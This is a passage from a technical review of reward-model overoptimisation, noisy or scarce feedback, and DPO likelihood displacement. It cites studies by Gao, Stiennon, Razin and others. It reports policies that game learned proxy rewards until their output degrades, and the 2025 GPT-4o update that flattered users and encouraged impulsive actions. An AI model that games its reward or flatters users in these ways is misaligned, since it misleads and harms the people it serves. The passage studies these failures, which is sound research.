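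Some of the dialect also matches biases that the team measured directly. They added the question "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so a quarter of the time. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so a plea for help often belongs in a good summary, and the smaller model seems to have learned to reward the plea itself. The link to "pls halp" is an inference, since the team ran the two tests separately. Both reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the models scored the improved version higher roughly two times in three, while human judges preferred it about three times in four.

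The published samples leave little doubt that the over-optimised summaries were worse than those of the supervised starting policy, $\pi_0$. However, Stiennon and colleagues compared them with human-written summaries and give no figure for a fall below the supervised baseline, so the comparison with $\pi_0$ depends on reading the samples. Their study is still probably the best evidence from human evaluation that optimising a learned reward can ruin a policy.

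A learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, a programmed score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A fixed formula like this avoids the errors of learning, but it can still measure quality poorly. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

### When the feedback itself points the wrong way

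The synthetic experiments define the gold model as the truth, so they cannot measure any difference between what the labels reward and what people want. In the forum post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the paper's first author, leogao, suggests that most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do plausibly lies in this difference. In the replies, leogao distinguishes the data's failure to reflect human intent, as when people choose answers that merely look good to them, from the reward model's loss of validity on unfamiliar answers and its imperfect fit to the data.

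A riddle in the appendix of Gao and colleagues' paper illustrates the last of these, apparently unintentionally. The question is what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 sampled answers, a small proxy ranked the correct one, "A sponge", highest, and its gold score was 0.48. With 100, the top-ranked answer was a muddle about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34, which is the kind of failure the experiment was designed to detect. With 30,000, it was a pedantic definition of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so the experiment rated it better than the correct answer.

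The same kind of error reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The company judged the update against that earlier version, which had itself been through RL, rather than against an imitation policy. One round of feedback training therefore turned out worse than another, but nobody outside the company knows how either compares with the model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

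OpenAI trains these models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is informative. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In terms of the identity, the error was the difference between how much an answer pleases a user in the moment and how well it serves them, and the update moved the policy toward answers where this difference is large.

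OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. For very small steps, signals that each help a little should also help together, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. So either the combined update moved the policy far enough to reach answers where the covariance had changed sign, or the separate tests had also missed the harm. The second explanation is easy to believe, since OpenAI says none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

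OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new reward signal. Any liking for flattery that misled the training would also have raised the model's test results.

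## How much feedback is needed, and how much noise can it bear?

The feedback behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update rewarded the wrong behaviour. When fine-tuning makes a policy worse, a simpler possible explanation is that there was too little feedback or that too much of it was wrong. Feedback can be scarce in two ways. A team may have few tasks, such as a single maths problem or a single demonstrated situation, but be able to grade as many attempts at them as it likes. Or it may have few labels, so that most of the policy's outputs are never judged. Wrong labels are a separate problem that can also affect large datasets.

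### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much true reward a given number of comparisons can buy in their simplified world of Gaussian rewards and a reward-blind starting policy. The rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

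$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once through $K$ and once through $M$. The bound through $K$ starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any $t>0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[t(R-\mu)] \;\le\; K+\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big]$$

Because the starting policy does not depend on the rewards, the reward $R$ of its answer is an ordinary Gaussian draw, and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing over $t$ gives the upper bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same one Mroueh derived.

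The bound through $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ Gaussian draws, and the best of $N$ draws beats the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average.

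One way to get a policy close to this ceiling is to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, rank the answers by their share of wins, and choose the top-ranked one from a random subset of about $e^K$ suitable answers. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling. This also holds when the labels are noisy, but it takes more comparisons.

The team tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained small reward models on those labels. They then measured the largest true gain that best-of-$n$ sampling achieved with each small model on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. A curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the results for the ten smallest models with an $R^2$ of 0.992. The $R^2$ was 0.803 for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for a straight line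 in $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the first, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, so the data for these models show that the gain grows slowly with $M$ but not that it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically.

The growth really is slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 1.4 times. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. (The fitted curve has a free constant $a$, so the measured gain need not grow by the same factor.)

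Noise did not change the pattern much. In a second set of runs, the team drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The fit was still good, with an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963. But this noise is mild. Under that formula, a pair 3 points apart gets the wrong label only 5% of the time, so most of the flipped labels belong to pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm.

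The law can't by itself explain a policy that ends up worse than it started, because it gives a ceiling on gains. As the data shrink, the ceiling falls toward zero, but nothing in the formula pushes the policy below its start. The experiment could not have revealed such a fall either. It reports the best point on each curve, which can't be lower than the start because best-of-1 is the starting policy. The team also found that point by looking at the true reward, which an engineer can't do. They selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, which they leave to future work.

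Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Taken literally, that would allow at most about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons. But the successful summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues had moved 14 and 18 nats, and RL uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The rule is therefore not a usable limit for RL as it stands.

In this experiment, the team kept 300 comparisons per prompt and varied the number of prompts from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. The slow growth may therefore be due as much to the number of prompts as to the number of comparisons.

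### Below 2,000 comparisons

In Gao and colleagues' earlier experiments, reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even though every label was correct. The true reward after optimisation was correspondingly poor. Above that threshold, all the models improved with more data. Larger models generally improved faster, but they needed nearly as many comparisons to reach the threshold.

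The reward models trained on small datasets lacked information about new pairs, and more updates on the same data couldn't supply it. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the true reward, while four times as many comparisons, seen once each, helped substantially.

A reward model that performs at chance is useless but not necessarily harmful. If its scores are unrelated to quality, best-of-$n$ sampling picks an answer at random, so average quality stays the same as the starting policy's. RL is riskier because it uses those scores to update the network's weights, which may change the policy in any direction.

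The 2,000 figure is also specific to the set-up. Gao and colleagues mention other internal results that contradicted their finding that large and small models share the threshold. A learner that has less to learn from the labels can work with fewer of them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe picked the preferred answer about 58–62% of the time, close to the rate of about 63% at which human annotators agree with each other on those pairs. On another dataset, Nectar, the probe reached 75–80%.

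They then compared two ways to use 500 labels. One model trained directly on the 500 labelled pairs, while the other trained on 50,000 pairs labelled by the probe. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A separate language model, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, judged the two models' answers to 500 prompts. In further runs, the direct model received more real labels while the probe was still trained on 500. The table shows the percentage of wins for the model trained on probe labels, then for the direct model; the rest were ties.

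| Model | 500 direct labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 |

With a few hundred real labels, the probe's 50,000 rough guesses tended to be more useful than the labels alone, but for most of the models this reversed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. For Gemma it reversed earlier, since 1,000 direct labels already beat the probe.

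### Runs that lost to their own starting point

Galatolo and Beloucif also compared each probe-labelled model with the SFT checkpoint it started from, which is the comparison that defines degradation. They tried DPO and three related methods, IPO, CPO and KTO, on all five models. Their table reports wins and ties together, and by that measure only one of the twenty combinations, Gemma 3 4B with IPO, fell below half, at 32.4%. When ties are excluded, the fine-tuned model lost more often than it won in six of the twenty.

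| Model and method | Fine-tuned model wins (%) | SFT checkpoint wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, IPO | 21.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 29.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CPO | 34.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B, CPO | 35.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, KTO | 25.0 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, CPO | 38.4 | 39.8 |

The last row is too close to count as a win or a loss. The other five are losses by this judge's standard, and all five models trained with DPO beat their checkpoints.

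The probe's mistakes don't seem to explain the worst case. Gemma trained with IPO on the full 50,000 original labels did no better than the probe-labelled model, which won 21% of comparisons between the two, lost 6% and tied the rest. Both sets of labels seem to have led to much the same damaged policy, and the researchers note that at least one of the two models sometimes produced degenerate text.

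As a control, the researchers also trained models on pairs labeled by coin flip. On Nectar and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, IPO with random labels beat IPO with probe labels in all ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. With Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, random labels won 92% to 2%. This happened even though the probe's labels were right 60–80% of the time on these datasets.

The likely reason is that training on random labels barely changes an IPO model. IPO pushes the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, measured relative to the reference policy, toward a fixed target. Reversing a label reverses the sign of the target, so coin-flip labels give an average target of zero, which the reference policy already meets. The results on HH-RLHF fit this account. For every model except Gemma, the probe-labelled IPO model won or tied about as often against the random-label model as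 against the SFT checkpoint. The two rates were 91% and 92% for Qwen 3 14B, 64% and 64% for Llama 3.2 1B, 72% and 73% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and 46% and 51% for Llama 3.2 3B.

If random-label IPO also stayed near the checkpoint on Nectar and UltraFeedback, then training on informative labels left most of those models well below their starting point. This is an inference, because the paper compares models with the SFT checkpoint only on HH-RLHF. The results also rely on an automatic judge whose verdict conflicted with that of human annotators on one of these IPO configurations, Llama 3.2 3B on HH-RLHF. The annotators preferred the probe-labelled model to the random-label one by 53% to 26%, whereas the judge favoured the random-label model by 54% to 28%. The human test was small, with 250 pairs spread over six comparisons.

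Whether random labels damage a policy depends on the loss. They were harmful under KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Gemma's probe-labelled KTO model only just beat the SFT checkpoint, 44% to 41%, but it beat the random-label model 74% to 2%, so the random-label model must have fallen far below the checkpoint.

Label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels, treats each label as wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$. The best predicted probability for the preferred answer is then $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, so training stops pushing the two answers apart at a finite gap. Galatolo and Beloucif tried this with DPO on their smallest model. Without smoothing, the probe-labelled model won 17% of comparisons against the model trained on 50,000 original labels and lost 63%. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, it won 25% and lost 33%. Most of the improvement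 came from lost comparisons becoming ties, as one would expect if smoothing mainly limits how far the policy moves.

### Demonstrations or preferences on a fixed budget

A team that can collect only a few hundred examples has to decide which kind. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs to find the best split between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO or KTO. They covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, and mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

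With fewer than about 1,000 training examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best results came from making a growing share of them preferences, often three quarters. The split could matter more than the total. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

The study measures what a preference pair is worth compared with a demonstration, so its result for small budgets doesn't show that a few hundred preference pairs make a policy worse. Suppose a team has 500 examples and splits them evenly between demonstrations and preference pairs. Preference training then starts from a policy that learned from 250 demonstrations, while the policy used for comparison learned from 500. If the two-stage policy does worse, the cause may be the missing 250 demonstrations, and preference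 training may still have improved on its own starting point.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in maths. The pretrained model often answered without showing any steps, and it learned neither the required format nor much accuracy from 10,000 preference pairs. Moving a tenth of the budget or less to demonstrations raised scores on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, by 15–20%. Weakening the pull toward the pretrained model with a smaller $\beta$ also helped slightly. The problem is one of coverage, because feedback can't do much for a style of answer that the policy hardly ever produces.

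Cost does not change the advice much. The researchers paid \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per preference label from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Published estimates for human work suggest that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a preference label. Demonstrations were the better buy only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than preference labels.

### A few hundred grasps, used for too long

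*Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest robot example of a policy falling below its starting point when fine-tuned on scarce data. The researchers trained the base policy by RL, first on records of 580,000 grasps and then on another 28,000 attempts, so the example is only an analogy for the failure of an imitation policy.

The team changed the conditions. Moving the gripper 10 cm sideways, for example, cut the success rate from 86% to under 50%. They ran the base policy for up to 800 attempts under the new conditions, then continued training on a fixed mixture of old and new data without using the robot again. In one run with 400 new grasps, performance rose until about 500,000 gradient steps, then dropped steeply to below that of the base policy and never recovered. The team attributes the drop to overfitting.

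The policy succeeded 91% of the time when it was trained on the same number of new grasps but training stopped at 500,000 steps. That was therefore enough data for a large gain, and the damage came from continuing to train on it. The engineers could have detected the damage only by putting the policy back on the robot, because they had no other way to measure success.

The team fine-tuned for the same 500,000 steps on all 36 combinations of task and dataset size. Twelve of the resulting policies did worse than the base policy, and eleven of those were fine-tuned on 200 grasps or fewer. Most of the twelve shortfalls are small enough to be chance, because the team tested each policy on as few as 50 grasps. More data did not reliably help. On the task with a longer gripper, where the base policy succeeded 75% of the time, success after fine-tuning was 93%, 67%, 80%, 51%, 90% and 69% as the number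 of grasps doubled from 25 to 800. The team calls performance in the low-data range unstable, which seems fair.

### One demonstration or one problem, and thousands of graded attempts

Scarce data seems much less dangerous when the only shortage is of tasks. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot. In one experiment, a small policy learned a task from 50 demonstrations in one scene and then saw a single demonstration of the same task in a different scene. Across five such pairs of scenes, imitation alone succeeded about 5% of the time. RL then raised the success rate in the best case from 3.5% to 97.2%, which the team reports took no more than 15 rounds of training.

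For each starting situation the policy made 16 attempts, and the simulator marked each a success or a failure. The training signal for attempt $k$ was its own result minus the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k-\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j\ne k}R_j$$

If all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, every $A_k$ was zero and the algorithm discarded the group. It used no critic or reward model, so errors in a learned score could not affect training.

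The policy therefore received a lot of feedback even though it started from a single demonstration. Each round used 160 attempts from groups with mixed results, so 15 rounds used 2,400 correct labels, not counting the discarded groups. The demonstration made success possible. At a 3.5% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has about a 43% chance of containing at least one success, whereas a policy with a 0% success rate would learn nothing from any number of attempts.

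Harder transfers gave smaller but still large gains. When the goal changed and the scene stayed the same, imitation from three demonstrations succeeded 0.7% of the time on average, and RL raised this to 59.7%. With ten demonstrations, RL raised average success from 29.4% to 79.7%. On a suite of ten long tasks with five demonstrations each, success rose from 50.2% to 71.4%. These results all come from simulation, where attempts are easy to run and the success signal is exact.

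Language models can get by on even fewer tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model pretrained heavily on maths, by RL on a single problem. A program checked whether the final answer was right, an arrangement known as RL with verifiable rewards. Accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Two problems gave 74.8% and 36.6%. (The starting model was pretrained and had not been through SFT, but the team saw similar gains with models that had been through further training.)

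Labels were plentiful here too, since each step used 1,024 sampled answers to the one problem. The model was already solving it almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Its working on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million answers, and even then its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

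The model learned less from the feedback than its 37.6-point gain in MATH500 accuracy suggests. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, which was also true of training on the full dataset. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output more, accuracy still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain with the reward. Almost every problem they tried gave a gain of 30 points or more, except for two so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

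*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked better than any natural one. This approach beat training on larger datasets on various reasoning benchmarks.

### When wrong labels slow learning and when they reverse it

The problem that Wang and colleagues used most is labelled with a slightly wrong answer. It asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the label is 12.8. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. RL therefore rewarded the less accurate answer and penalised the better one, but the model still improved at mathematics. Both answers require the same reasoning up to the last step, so rewarding 12.8 reinforced mostly sound work.

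A simple calculation shows how much noise a checker can have in general. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability $u$ and an incorrect one with probability $v$, whatever the answer looks like. If the policy is right a fraction $s$ of the time, its average reward is

$$u\,s+v\,(1-s)=v+J\,s,\qquad J=u-v$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this $J$, known as Youden's index, to measure how far a checker is from random guessing. If $J$ is positive, a higher average reward always means more correct answers. A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has $J=0.5$, so its signal is half as strong as a perfect checker's. At $J=0$ there is no signal, and below zero incorrect answers earn more reward on average than correct ones.

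The calculation holds only if the checker's errors are unrelated to the answer's content. A checker with a high $J$ can still be exploited if it wrongly accepts one particular kind of answer, because the policy can learn to produce that kind. *Rate or Fate?* notes that labels written by AI systems can contain such systematic biases.

Experiments on noise also need labels that are actually wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the view that this form of training tolerates bad data. Earlier studies had used answers from weak models as "noisy" labels, and some of those answers may have been correct, so the researchers re-checked the labels to make sure they were wrong. They also tested labels chosen at random between 1 and 1,000. Unlike a random reward, such a label gives nearly every attempt a score of zero because the model will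 hardly ever match it, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that a reward that ignores the answer can still improve one family of models, although by this reasoning it should teach them nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several kinds of reward and measured the change in the model's accuracy on MATH-500.

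| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| One problem with a correct label | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to clipping, which GRPO, the algorithm used, applies to limit each update, as PPO does. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$, clipping blocks updates that would raise the token's probability further but allows those that would lower it, so random rewards lower it on average. Once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$, the reverse holds, and random rewards raise it on average. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because that would require a probability of 1.08.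 It can still reach the lower limit, so random rewards raise its probability on average and thus strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

In Qwen's case that included the useful habit of writing out its reasoning as program code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, reports that the model did this about 65% of the time before training and more than 90% afterwards, and that its accuracy rose and fell with this share. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and warns that a model with less varied output can settle on poor solutions.

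Other models had no such habit to strengthen. Only correct labels helped Olmo2-7B, and only informative rewards helped Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Some uninformative rewards left these models below their starting scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, confirms that the effect does not carry over to other model families.

Later criticism concerns what the gains on Qwen mean. Chandak and colleagues argued that RL should at least beat the improvement possible without training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and they cited the low starting score in this study as one of their cases. The follow-up supports their argument. Adding an irrelevant piece of text to the prompt, with no training, raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did.

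Another objection is that Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internals and concluded that spurious rewards switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Qwen could have both the code habit and the memorised answers. Either way, the gain came from something already in the model, so it is not evidence that another policy could withstand the same feedback.

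### What perfect comparisons leave out

Comparisons can make a policy worse even when the labels are unlimited and free of error. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use an argument from voting theory to prove this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, which matters when a policy can't tell in advance which strategy suits which prompt and has to use one for all of them.

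The following values fit an example in the paper. Three prompts look alike to the policy, and it can answer with any of three strategies.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average true reward | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Strategy C is the best overall, but A beats it on two prompts out of three. Earlier work had shown that standard preference training is equivalent to a Borda count, an election in which each voter gives candidates points according to rank. If the prompts are the voters, and first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. A policy that began with C and followed the comparisons faithfully would switch to A, and its average true reward would fall from 0.90 to 0.67.

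The general theorem applies to every pretrained model and every method of learning from error-free comparisons. For any combination of the two, there is some goal on which the best achievable policy beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show how often real tasks resemble it. Noise in the comparisons can help. If people disagree more often when two answers are close in quality, one can infer the size of the difference from the rate of disagreement, but only by knowing how the two are related.

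Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning is a real example of strategy C. A model that goes back to check its work does reasonably well on everything, but looks long-winded whenever the direct route succeeds. For each of 50 maths and logic questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. One remedy is to ask for a few numerical scores alongside the comparisons. In the voting model, the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of scores is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

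## Why can training directly on preference pairs lower the quality of the output?

The voting example shows that error-free comparisons can favour the wrong strategy. Training a policy directly on preference pairs carries the further risk that it can learn to rank every pair correctly and still become less likely to give the preferred answers, because the usual loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one.

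### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy $\pi$ would be the best one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Substituting the rest into the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss:

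$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy also serves as its own reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the *implicit reward* of an answer. Engineers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of pairs, without RL or sampling new answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO as one member of a family of losses. Replacing $-\log\sigma$ with a squared error gives IPO, and replacing it with a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap is wide enough, gives SLiC.

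All three losses depend on the two log-probabilities only through their difference. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −12. The table shows two ways training could change these values, with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Start | Both fall | They move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −12 | −22 | −16 |
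| Gap | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Preferred answer, relative to the start | – | 55 times less likely | 7 times more likely |

The loss can improve just as much when the policy almost stops giving the answer that people preferred as when it keeps giving that answer.

The KL penalty in the original objective ought to discourage this, but the DPO loss retains little of it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss follows from a weaker objective, which penalises departures from $\pi_0$ only on the answers that appear in the data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under the weaker objective gives every answer in the data, including the preferred ones, at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its starting probability. This bound arises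 because the function that defines the KL divergence, $t\log t$ with $t=\pi/\pi_0$, is lowest at $t=1/e$. The theorem describes an optimum, not the path of a real training run, but it shows that the DPO loss alone does not keep the policy near its start.

### Where the lost probability goes

In the case where both answers become less likely, their combined probability falls from about 5 in 100,000 to less than 1 in a million. The difference must go to answers outside the pair, and the loss has no term for their quality.

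Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example in which a prompt has three possible answers. The data contain one comparison that prefers the first answer to the second and one that prefers the second to the first. If $\pi_0$ gives those two answers equal probability, every policy that also gives them equal probability minimises the DPO loss, whether it gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and the third answer 98%. They then trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both paths lost probability during training, and some paths outside the data gained a substantial share.

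RL with a separate reward model at least partly guards against this. If the policy drifts toward the third answer, that answer appears among its samples, so the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. The score may still be wrong, as in the example where answer C took over.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They studied it in a simple setting where each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. They first trained each model by SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO ten times, each time on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table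 gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

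The largest fall in the table, in the last row, is harmless. In the other three rows, part of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Displacement doesn't require the small models, large datasets or SFT stage that earlier researchers had blamed. It occurred here with a single training example in a model of 8 billion parameters, and the team also found it without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO.

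### Why similar answers are dangerous

Razin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its score is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. To widen the gap between the preferred token $y_w$ and the rejected token $y_l$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This also changes the score of every other token, depending on how well its vector lines up with that difference.

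A one-dimensional caricature shows how this can go wrong. Let the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" be the numbers 1, −1 and −2, so that "Never" is a stronger "No". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training increases $h$. An increase of 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, which widens the gap as intended. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. Because the two training tokens point the same way, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and what remains can point toward the opposite meaning. (The full derivative also contains terms that push the preferred token up, so displacement occurs only when the others outweigh them.)

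For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the whole text matter too. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h_{w,k},\ \sum_{k} h_{l,k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_{w,k}\Big\|^2$$

where $h_{w,k}$ and $h_{l,k}$ are the embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred and the rejected answer. The theory treats these embeddings as freely adjustable and covers only the momentary direction of change, so it needed an experimental test. The team sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers fell, without exception. In the subsets with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Counting how many edits separate the two texts, a measure that earlier researchers had suggested,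 did not predict displacement.

### Training a model to refuse made it comply

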